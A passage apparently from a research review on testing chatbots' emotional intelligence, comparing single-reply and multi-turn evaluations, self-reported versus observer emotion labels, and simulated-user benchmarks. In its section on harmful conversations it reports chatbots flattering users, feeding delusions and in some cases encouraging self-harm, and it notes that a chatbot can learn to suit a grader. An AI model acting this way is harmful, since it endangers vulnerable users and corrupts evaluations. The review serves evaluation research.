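Starting with single replies was sensible because chatbots of the time often failed to acknowledge a feeling at all. Rashkin and colleagues found that human raters judged models that used the dataset to be more empathetic than models trained only on internet conversations. A test of the next reply could measure that improvement, but it couldn't show whether the speaker would have felt better or gone on talking.

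In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on a public forum with the replies physicians had posted there. Raters preferred ChatGPT's answers and found them more empathetic. A 2025 replication, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reached the same result with a large online sample. It also found that people rated a reply as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written it, whether or not one had. Chatbot replies attributed to a physician received the highest ratings.

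So the ratings partly reflected beliefs about the author. Length may matter too. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared chatbot and physician advice about medicines, and the physicians did better. The chatbot's median answer length was 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians. Evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 judgements.

The replication found that the chatbot's replies contained more validation, more praise for seeking help and more encouragement to follow up. A forum comparison ends before anyone follows up, so a physician who writes two sentences and a good question may be rated poorly even if they would do well in a consultation.

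### What appears only over several turns

Moods change during a conversation. A woman who is angry at her landlord in her first message may, by her sixth, be frightened of losing her flat, and a reply that still matches her anger no longer fits. Replaying the conversation can test whether a model detects the change.

Advice also has to come at the right time. Telling a newly separated man to see a lawyer may be callous in the first reply and useful in the fifth. Someone who grades only first replies has to decide whether a first reply should contain advice at all, and a chatbot can then learn to always give or always withhold advice to suit the grader.

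Failures are hardest to catch when every reply looks kind. Suppose a man says his colleagues ignored him at lunch, and the chatbot says that must have hurt. He says they planned it, and the chatbot says it makes sense that he feels targeted. Ten messages later, both treat a campaign against him as fact, although no single reply would have alarmed a grader.

*How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (2026), a Psychiatric Times commentary by the psychiatry professors Frances and Ruffalo, says that a good therapist accepts the emotion while gently questioning the meaning the person attaches to it. They propose that experienced psychotherapists compare chatbots with human clinicians, without knowing which is which, as each talks with people playing patients. They predict that current chatbots would "fail decisively". They may be right about some chatbots, but they offer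 no results from such a test.

In this invented example, two chatbots misread a user and only one recovers. Tom tells both that his sister hasn't spoken to him since their mother's funeral. Both reply that this must be painful on top of the loss and suggest a short letter that asks for nothing in return. Tom writes that he doesn't want advice. The first chatbot drops the suggestion and asks what the silence has been like. The second says it understands, then suggests that a text message might be easier.

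The two chatbots get the same mark on a test of first replies. In a replay, both might correctly predict that Tom wants someone to listen, and the second would not lose marks for ignoring its own prediction. A script would separate them, but only because Tom's second message happens to fit their first reply. If a chatbot had opened with a question instead, Tom's scripted message would still complain about advice it never gave.

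Only a live exchange shows what Tom does next. He might tell the first chatbot about an argument at the hospital, but write "ok, thanks" to the second and leave. A grader who saw only the "ok, thanks" might count the second conversation as a success.

### Why repair matters more as conversations get longer

Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance of misreading the person at each turn, independent of the other turns. It would score 95% on a test of single replies, but about 64% of its 20-turn conversations would contain at least one misreading (1 − 0.95^20).

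Now suppose that it repairs 80% of its misreadings in the next reply. Then only 1% of turns leave a lasting misreading, and about 82% of 20-turn conversations (0.99 to the power of 20) have none.

| Misreadings per turn | Share repaired | 20-turn conversations with no lasting misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 36% |
| 5% | 20% | 44% |
| 2.5% | None | 60% |
| 5% | 80% | 82% |

With these numbers, a chatbot that misreads people as often as before but usually recovers outperforms one that misreads them half as often but never recovers. A test of single replies would rank the second chatbot higher.

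Real mistakes are probably not independent. A chatbot that wrongly decides someone is angry will tend to interpret the next message as angry too. If misreadings cluster this way, more than 36% of conversations will have none, but the rest will have several each, and correcting a misreading early will prevent more harm.

### The same task in one message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best controlled comparison of short and long exchanges, though it tests tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising, not emotion. It takes 600 instructions from existing tests and splits each one into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. The single-turn version gives the model all of this at once. In the longer version, a simulated user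 first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies at most one further fact per turn.

Fifteen models attempted the tasks, with ten runs for each instruction in each setting. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread over several messages. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions did not itself cause the drop.

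The models' consistency fell much more than their ability. Laban and colleagues measured ability by each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) and consistency by the gap between those and its bad runs (the 10th). The good runs scored 16% lower than in the single-turn version, while the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to guess at missing facts, propose a full solution too early and then stick to it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between.

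This could also happen in an emotional conversation, since people in distress also reveal their situation in pieces. A woman who says she can't sleep may mention only in her fourth message that her son has stopped calling. A chatbot that has already settled on a bedtime routine may go on refining it. This is an extrapolation, though, because the snowball problem has one right answer and doesn't require judging whether someone wants to talk about what is troubling them.

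Two later papers question what the drop means. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a gap between what users intend and how models interpret that intent, rather than to a lack of ability. The drop would still matter in a test of emotional intelligence, because working out what a person wants is a large part of the skill.

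In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to behave over several turns as they already did in one, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Chen and colleagues say that even the leading models still did worse over several turns. But if training can remove most of that gap, the 39% figure, which describes a group of models from 2025, could go out of date quickly.

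### Anthropic's and OpenAI's results on distress

Anthropic published single-turn and multi-turn results for conversations about suicide and self-harm in December 2025. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released with the model in September, contains another set. Fable 5.2 succeeded that model in November. The figures below are for models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The single-reply column covers messages that suggest risk.

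| Model | Published | Good single replies | Good whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | December 2025 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | December 2025 | 98.7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 98.6% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | September 2026 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) |
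| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 differ by only 1.4 points when judged on single replies but by 30 points when judged on whole conversations, so the single-reply scores show little of the improvement.

The two tests differ in more than length, so the table doesn't show that length alone makes conversations worse. In the September card, a single reply passes if it doesn't facilitate harm, while a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic's experts specify the persona and tactics of the simulated user in these conversations. The criteria Anthropic described for the multi-turn test in December included asking clarifying questions and offering resources without being overbearing. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous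 help in the other 40% of conversations.

The accumulation of small risks over many turns probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. Fable 5.1 failed on 0.7% of single messages. If it failed at that rate on every turn, 87% of 20-turn conversations would still have no failures, and that figure would fall to 60% only after about 73 turns. Harder situations, stricter grading and a real decline over the conversation could each explain the rest. To tell these apart, a tester could give the same model the message that came just before each failure, without the history, and grade the reply by the same criteria.

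The system prompt made a large difference. With the one Anthropic uses on its website, Fable 5.1 passed 94% (± 7) of conversations, which is closer to what most users would experience. The 60% result is a warning to companies that build their own products on the model. The results also can't show whether Opus 5 was worse than Opus 4.5, because Anthropic updates its tests between releases.

Outside testing gives some support to the higher figure. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) that chatbots had improved at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions. A later assessment using accounts that represented teenagers found that Claude maintained its crisis response even when testers pushed back or changed the subject (Common Sense Media,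 2026).

Anthropic's December results include a test of recovery that doesn't need a live user. The company took real conversations in which users had described mental health struggles, and which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and asked newer models to continue them. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Putting an existing dialogue in the prompt makes it possible to measure one step of repair if the dialogue already contains a mistake. It can't measure how often a model makes such mistakes itself, or whether the person accepts the repair.

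The same method gave much worse results for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of conversations and Haiku 4.5 in 37%, although both had done very well when a second Claude model played the user and a third graded the transcript. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.5 is warmer and pushes back less. The company also used a broad set of old conversations, not just ones that had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction. Still, a good score in simulated conversations didn't guarantee a good score in conversations already under way.

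In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rates, but a company has little reason to invent such a weakness in its own product.

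Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. It also reported an estimated "over 95% reliability" in a set of long conversations. OpenAI chose the two sets separately and doesn't explain how it calculated reliability, so the figures don't show that long conversations are easier. Clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

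OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with requests that seem harmless until one reads the earlier messages. After an update, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These numbers are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements.

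The same update gave ChatGPT short notes on safety concerns from earlier chats, because a warning sign may appear in one chat and the related request in another, days later. Even a test of one whole conversation would miss that connection. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

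### Conversations that ended in harm

Laboratory tests cover the failures that their designers thought of. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead examines real chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots and whose messages showed signs of delusional thinking. Some believed they had discovered new physics, and others that they had awakened a conscious machine. The team, which included Paech of EQ-Bench, defined 28 categories of message and used a language model to label all 391,562 messages.

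More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots often restated the user's idea, praised it and said it had grand implications. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message from either side.

That last figure doesn't show that romantic replies keep people talking, because someone already absorbed in a conversation is more likely both to declare love and to stay. Moore and colleagues accept that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

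The researchers also checked by hand every message the model had marked as suicidal, and confirmed 69. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of these cases, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. A grader who looked only for warmth would have passed some replies that neither discouraged self-harm nor pointed to outside help.

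The study is useful evidence of what can go wrong, but these percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general, because Moore and colleagues sought out people who had come to harm. Most of the conversations (81%) were with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model notorious for its flattery in 2025. The language model's labels matched the human majority only moderately well, with 78% accuracy.

The median conversation in these logs had 14 messages, or about seven turns, but the average was about 82 messages (391,562 ÷ 4,761 conversations), so a minority must have been very long. A ten-turn test would cover a typical conversation but miss most of what happened in the longest ones.

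### What single replies are still good for

A single bad reply can be enough to reject a chatbot. If a chatbot answers someone's first mention of suicide by describing methods, evaluators don't need to test a longer conversation. The first reply also matters because a person who feels dismissed may leave before the chatbot can reply again.

Single-turn results are also easier to reproduce. Laban and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. At the lowest setting, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs shrank from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the whole task at once. When it received the task in pieces, the gap was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user also at the lowest setting. A small change in an early reply can send the rest of a conversation in a different direction.

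This makes long tests imprecise unless they include many conversations. If Anthropic's margin of ± 14 points for Fable 5.1 is a standard 95% margin, it is about what 50 independent conversations would give. Reducing it to ± 3 would take roughly 1,000. Laban and colleagues spent about $5,000 to simulate more than 200,000 conversations, but it would be expensive to have clinicians read 1,000 transcripts.

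Adding turns doesn't always change which models score highest. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, and on the five tasks that all of them attempted, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the three highest published averages in both the single-turn and multi-turn settings. The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.9, so the single-turn test would have been enough for someone who only wanted to choose a strong model.

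But those 15 models ranged from very weak to very strong, and almost any two rankings of models that different will agree, as with EQ-Bench and MMLU. In Anthropic's September results, the Claude models all scored close to perfect on single replies, and their order was almost reversed on whole conversations, with Mythos 5 going from first to last. The margins of error overlap too much to treat that reversal as real, or to give any reason to trust the single-turn order.

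How long a test should be depends on the failure it is meant to catch. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became unreliable when an instruction was split across only two turns, so adding one turn to a single-turn test may be worthwhile. Two turns are enough to see whether a chatbot stops giving Tom advice after he asks it to stop. Catching a slow drift into agreement takes dozens of turns, and the user has to respond to what the chatbot says.

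## Choosing whose account of the feeling counts

A test of any length needs someone to say what the person was feeling before anyone can score whether the chatbot noticed. In a real conversation the participant can do this, but many designers use outside annotators, partly because they are easier to recruit.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

An emotion label can describe a felt, expressed or perceived emotion. Suppose a man types, "Great, my brother is coming for Christmas after all." He dreads the visit (the felt emotion), he means to sound mildly annoyed (the expressed emotion), and a stranger who reads the message thinks he is pleased (the perceived emotion).

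Any of the three could be a sensible reference answer. A chatbot meant to support the man needs to detect his dread. A program that warns him how his message might strike his brother needs to predict that it can sound pleased. Problems arise when a designer uses strangers' labels to claim that a chatbot understands how its users feel.

Strong agreement among the strangers doesn't justify that claim. They all read the same words and know the same conventions, so they can all make the same mistake. If all five take "Great" literally, they agree perfectly but are wrong, because the man dreads Christmas.

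### Kappa and F1

Raw agreement can be high for a rare emotion even when an annotator does little better than chance. In this invented example, an author and an annotator each mark the angry messages in the same set of 100.

| | Annotator marks anger | Annotator doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author marks anger | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Author doesn't | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 76 messages (8 + 68), so raw agreement is 76%. But two people who each marked 20 messages at random would agree on about 68 of them. They would both mark about 4 (20% of 20) and both leave out about 64 (80% of 80). Cohen's kappa measures how far the pair gets from chance towards perfect agreement:

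kappa = (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. An annotator who never marked anger would reach a higher raw agreement, 80%, but a kappa of 0. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to more than two raters or several labels per message.

F1 ignores the messages that neither person marked. It combines precision, the fraction of the annotator's marks that match the author's, with recall, the fraction of the author's marks that the annotator found. Here both are 8 out of 20, so F1 is 0.4. When the two differ, F1 is closer to the lower one. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all emotions, so relief counts as much as joy even if it is much rarer. F1 does not correct for chance, so an annotator who marked all 100 messages as angry would still score 0.33.

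### Authors and their readers

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) directly compared writers' and readers' judgments of the emotions in social media posts. The 123 participants, social media users in the United States, uploaded 729 of their own posts from the past year. They marked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral".

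Six paid annotators then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 | Macro F1 with seven broad categories |
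|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Annotators unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Kappa for individual emotions ranged from 0 to 0.45. Readers did best on anger, love and sadness, and worst on realization, relief and approval. Human annotators did slightly better when they shared the author's background, but telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no difference.

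Confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, does not explain all of the readers' errors. Merging the 28 categories into seven raises the scores (last column), as any coarser list would, but the readers still missed a great deal. For example, one author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and marked love, excitement and optimism, which the words barely suggest.

The models outperformed the human annotators because they had higher recall, finding more of the authors' emotions, but their precision was no better. They labeled only 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors. A chatbot that did the same would find feelings in nearly every message, and might offer sympathy to someone who only wanted a vet's opening hours.

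The people who wrote the posts labelled what they thought their posts expressed, so the study doesn't measure how well readers detect what the writers felt. Detecting that could be even harder, since people often keep feelings out of what they write.

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) came closer to felt emotion and gave readers more context. It contains 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, averaging about 95 words, whose writers also labelled their own emotions. GPT-4o helped the writers assemble the accounts from their answers to questions. Five observers labelled each account in a subset of 500.

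| Who labelled the accounts | Macro F1, positive emotions | Macro F1, negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The two models did slightly better than people on this measure, though people did better on positive emotions when the researchers calculated F1 separately for each account. Neither people nor models came close to matching the authors' labels.

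Some of what they lacked was probably not in the text. The authors had also explained how they saw the event, for instance how much control they had over it. All six models in the study estimated the authors' views of the event more accurately when given those explanations. When the models had to write the explanations themselves, most did worse than with the account alone. In a conversation, a chatbot can ask for such an explanation.

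These results create a problem for anyone who uses human annotators to write an answer key. A model that matches authors better than the annotators do will lose marks whenever its answer agrees with the author's instead of theirs.

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen even with expert annotators. The researchers hid the emotion words in Reddit posts where people had named their own feelings, then asked language models to fill them in. GPT-4o chose the poster's exact word only 31% to 36% of the time, depending on the prompt. This standard is harsh, since "angry" counts as wrong if the poster wrote "furious".

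The researchers then chose 213 posts where the model's word for the feeling differed from the author's by more than a shade of meaning. Three experts on emotion compared the two words without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the author's in 89. They called both equally good in 5 cases and reached no majority in 22. If the experts' preferences had been the answer key, the model would have scored higher than the authors at naming the authors' own feelings in these posts.

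The experts often disagreed (kappa = 0.21), and many of the model's words may also have been true, since people can feel more than they name. But the comparison shows that a plausible label isn't necessarily the one the author would give.

### When observers agree mainly with one another

A customer service study illustrates the gap between agreement and accuracy. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 Dutch speakers chat with what they believed was an automated agent. Student workers actually wrote the replies and deliberately steered some chats towards a bad ending. Afterwards, the participants labelled their own messages from the first chat, and three observers labelled the same messages.

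The observers agreed moderately well with one another, with an alpha of 0.61. Their average alpha with the participants was 0.21.

Gratitude shows how this can happen. Observers agreed on it almost perfectly (kappa 0.96), probably because "thank you" is easy to spot. But of the messages that either the observer or the participant labelled as gratitude, only the observer chose that label for 56%, and both chose it for 28%. Many people type "thanks" to end a chat, whatever they feel. Relief, fear and admiration showed the opposite pattern, with only the participant reporting them in more than 70% of cases.

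A company that used the observers' labels to monitor its chatbot could therefore count many customers as grateful when they were just ending the chat politely. It would also miss much of the customers' relief, which might be a better sign than gratitude that the chatbot had solved a problem.

The participants' labels also have weaknesses. Participants were playing customers in invented scenarios, so someone whose imaginary flight was cancelled may have reported what a stranded passenger would feel. They labelled the first chat only after finishing all twelve, about an hour and a half of chatting. Unlike the observers, they had no training in the labels, so some of the disagreement may be about what "desire" or "annoyance" means. The study also predates ChatGPT, and people may write to chatbots differently now.

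### Valence and activation

Some researchers use scales instead of lists of emotions. The valence scale runs from negative to positive, and the activation scale runs from calm to excited. Terror and despair both have negative valence, but terror has much higher activation.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on observers' ratings can predict speakers' own ratings. They trained models on observer-rated podcast recordings and also tried general-purpose language models without extra training. Their main test was MuSE, a collection of two-minute monologues whose speakers rated themselves immediately afterwards. They measured agreement by concordance correlation, which is 1 only if two sets of ratings are identical.

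The match between the models' ratings and the speakers' own was about 0.3 for valence and close to 0 for activation. One audio model reached 0.48 for activation when the researchers compared it with observers' ratings, but 0.03 when they compared it with the speakers' own, so the same model could look competent or useless depending on who supplied the labels. The human observers' activation ratings didn't match the speakers' either.

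The match for valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the content was highly significant to the speaker. This is encouraging, since people who seek emotional support usually talk about things that matter to them. However, a language model rated the significance, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings for obvious errors. The same model made some of the best predictions. It may have given high ratings to passages where speakers spelled out their feelings, which would be easy to predict however significant the content was.

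Activation remained unpredictable, which matters for safety. Someone who asks a chatbot what a biopsy involves may be idly curious or close to panic, and could type the same question either way. An outside annotator who rates the message as calm is describing its wording, not necessarily how the person feels.

### Empathic accuracy experiments

Psychologists faced the same problem long before chatbots. In the early 1990s, William Ickes and colleagues developed a way to measure empathic accuracy, the ability to infer what another person is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, describe the procedure:

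1. A researcher films someone in a conversation or interview.
2. That person watches the recording, pauses it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down.
3. Other people watch the recording up to each of those moments and write down what they think the person had in mind.
4. Judges rate how closely each guess matches the person's own report.

In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, judges scored men's guesses about their partners' thoughts, giving 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content. The men earned about 20% of the possible points. If people do this badly with a partner they know well, we can't expect a stranger who labels a transcript to do much better.

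Working from a transcript is only a moderate handicap. In earlier experiments that Hodges and Kezer review, people who only heard the conversation did about as well as those who also saw it. People who read a transcript did worse than the listeners but better than people who watched the video without sound. People were also easier to judge accurately when they said what they were thinking, so an accuracy score depends partly on the person being judged.

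In Hodges and Kezer's own experiment, 326 White American students tried to infer the thoughts of nine men from the Middle East. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, students who relied on stereotypes did better, perhaps because the stereotypes were less negative than expected. So a person can score well by guessing what people of a certain kind usually think. Similarly, a chatbot that assumes every bereaved person is sad will often be right without paying attention to any of them individually. Designers should report the score such guessing would earn, and include people it would get wrong, like the man who felt relieved when his father died.

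Language models compare well with people at judging a speaker's emotions. Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their lives. The models judged the speakers' emotions at least as accurately as 127 students did, even though some of the students had watched videos of the stories. In the small pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), by contrast, three annotators matched participants' emotion labels slightly better than the best model did, but the annotators' F1 scores were still below 0.2.

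In *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023) tested 101 people, some of them therapists. They found that skill at recognising emotional expressions in audio and video clips only weakly predicted how well someone inferred a real speaker's unspoken feelings. If the same is true of chatbots, a chatbot's score for naming emotions in prepared material is a poor guide to how well it reads a particular user.

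### Problems with asking the person

Self-reports are the most direct evidence of what someone felt, but they contain errors too. People tend to overestimate how strong their past feelings were, especially unpleasant ones, according to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*. They also reconstruct old feelings from what they now think of the event. A woman who has since made up with her sister may remember their quarrel as less painful than it was.

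*Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things* describes a theory by Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore that helps explain such errors. People who report an emotion prefer the most specific information available. They start with the current feeling, then turn to memories of the particular moment, then to beliefs about how such situations usually feel, and finally to beliefs about themselves. The feeling is gone once the moment has passed, so later reports rely on the other three.

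Outside observers also rely on beliefs about how such situations usually feel, so a late self-report may agree with them more closely because it has become less accurate. Findings from El-Tawil and colleagues fit this explanation. In IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, the performers rated themselves after watching their recordings, and observers' ratings matched theirs fairly well (0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence). In MuSE, where speakers rated themselves without a recording, the match was far lower. The researchers think timing is the likely reason, although acting may also matter, since performers try to make emotions visible.

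Asking after every message reduces reliance on memory, but it interrupts the conversation. Frequent self-rating can also change how people respond, as *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* points out. Ickes's method is a reasonable compromise for a chatbot test. The participant finishes the conversation undisturbed, then immediately labels each message in the transcript.

Nobody can check a self-report against the feeling itself. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of the labels authors gave their own posts had no reasonable connection to the post, but kept them because a strange label may still be true. Some were probably careless clicks. If authors would change many of their labels when labeling the same posts again, no reader could score close to 1, and part of the gap between authors and readers would be noise. A designer can estimate this noise by asking participants to label some messages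 twice.

People are also poor judges of how they behaved. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 74% of participants thought they had encouraged the other person to say more, and 87% thought they had shown understanding. When language models graded the conversations, the figures were 18% and 9%. Those graders may have been too strict, but the participants' ratings were also unrelated to how well they did. Someone can be the authority on their own feelings without being a reliable judge of whether they communicated them clearly or listened.

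The most serious objection is that what someone wants may not be good for them. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to confirm that his friends are plotting against him, and afterwards reports that he wanted agreement and felt understood. Both reports may be accurate, but a test that used them as the standard for a good reply would give the chatbot a high score for feeding his suspicion. The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs fed users' suspicions in a similar way.

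Clinicians may also judge danger better than the person in it. A teenager with a plan to hurt himself may say that he is fine, and a clinician knows which details to worry about, although the clinicians who judged OpenAI's replies often disagreed. Their judgment of danger matters for deciding what the chatbot should do, but the teenager is still the best source on how he feels.

### Which label suits which question

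The person who receives a reply can judge how empathic it was using information that nobody else has. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) had 109 office workers rate a chatbot's empathy reply by reply in 695 conversations. The workers' reasons for their ratings drew partly on expectations they had never typed, and a language model that read the transcripts matched those ratings only loosely (a correlation of 0.37). A single poor reply considerably lowered a user's rating of the whole conversation, and an outsider may not recognise which reply it was.

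| What the test is meant to find out | Whose label to use | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| What the person felt | The person's | Collect it during the conversation or straight after |
| What they meant to convey | The person's | Ask about this separately from what they felt |
| How a message comes across to others | Several outside readers' | Report the disagreements as well as the majority view |
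| Whether the person felt understood | The person's | Don't treat it as proof that the reply was good for them |
| Whether the chatbot asked a question or stopped giving advice | Trained observers' | Define the behaviour precisely |
| Whether the person was at risk and the reply was safe | Clinicians' | Use several, and report how often they agree |

Many tests need more than one of these sources. If a participant reports feeling hopeless and wanting to be left alone, the report of hopelessness can be the reference answer for whether the chatbot recognised the feeling, but a clinician should decide whether leaving the person alone was acceptable.

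Using both kinds of label costs more, but perhaps less than expected. Sun and colleagues paid £4.20 for each author's account and labels, and £1.68 for each observer's labels. A designer with a small budget could collect labels from every participant and send clinicians only the conversations that mention possible danger.

Designers can also learn from the messages where participants and observers disagree. If the widow cancelling the phone contract is mainly irritated, a chatbot that offers long condolences has misread her, but it couldn't have known from her message how she felt. A better reply would deal with the contract, briefly acknowledge her loss and leave her room to say more. A test that only asks the chatbot to name her emotion gives no credit for that reply, so messages like hers are better for scoring the chatbot's replies.

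## Using simulated users and model judges

A live exchange needs someone to respond to each reply and someone to judge how the conversation went. Since 2025, many designers have given both jobs to language models, mainly because people are slow and expensive. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had models hold and grade about 17,800 short conversations for about $541, or three cents each.

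Replacing the person and replacing the rater carry different risks, although some tests use one model for both.

### One cycle of a simulated conversation

A scenario from *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test works. Lin has fallen out with Sam, a member of her friend group, over remarks about her promotion. Late at night, after a drink or two, she messages her closest friend, Wei. A language model called the simulator plays Lin, and the model being tested plays Wei.

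Each model receives a different description. Lin wants Wei to agree that Sam was out of line, and then either text Sam or drop Sam from the weekend plan. Unlike Lin, Wei knows that Sam's mother is in hospital, and has promised not to tell anyone. Wei's goal is to make Lin feel heard without taking sides before the facts are clear.

The simulator also keeps two hidden numbers between 0 and 100, one for Lin's anger and one for her trust in Wei. Each turn goes like this:

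1. The tested model writes Wei's reply.
2. The simulator writes private notes on what Lin needs most and whether the reply addressed it.
3. It adjusts anger and trust, normally by no more than 8 points each. A generic acknowledgement is worth 1 or 2 points, and a reply that deals with her actual concern is worth 3 to 5.
4. It writes Lin's next message in a tone that fits the new numbers. If her anger is above 60, she is sharp and brief.
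5. It decides whether Lin continues. The conversation has a limit of eight turns.

Suppose the tested model, playing Wei, suggests in its first reply that Sam may not have meant it. According to Lin's description, the simulator should escalate if Wei defends Sam before acknowledging Lin's hurt, so her anger might rise by 5 points, and she might answer, "So you don't believe me either?" The model then has to recover from its own mistake.

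### How EIBench turns anger and trust into a score

For both anger and trust, each scenario defines a starting level (scored 0), a level for a realistic good ending (+1) and a level for a clear breakdown (−1). The test scores each by how far it has moved from the start towards either ending, then averages the two scores.

In this invented example, a customer who wants a late refund ends the conversation calmer but a little less trusting.

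| | Start | Good ending | Breakdown | Final level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 75 | 45 | 95 | 60 | +0.5 |
| Trust | 15 | 45 | 0 | 12 | −0.2 |

Anger has moved halfway to the good ending (15 of 30 points), and trust has moved a fifth of the way to a breakdown (3 of 15). The average is +0.15, which the leaderboard would show as +15.

The choice of endings can affect the score as much as the conversation does. If the designer had counted an anger level of 60 as a good ending, the same conversation would have scored +0.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the levels for EIBench, although it was also one of the models being tested. A second language model checked them.

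EIBench has 2,222 scenarios, of which 2,009 are for training models and 213 for testing them. People wrote or collected the situations behind the test scenarios, and Gemini put them into the required format. There are four types:

| Type | Example | What the tested model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Support | A woman has lost her job after eight years and hasn't told her family | Comfort and steady her |
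| Defence | A customer demands a refund after the deadline | Keep to the limit while calming the customer |
| Repair | The model plays a partner who forgot an anniversary | Admit the mistake and rebuild trust |
| Charm | The model plays the new roommate of a reserved student | Break the ice without intruding |

Parks and colleagues said the skill of repair needs several turns. But these scenarios supply the mistake in advance, and the user complains about it in the first message, so the model doesn't have to detect it.

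### What the EIBench scores show

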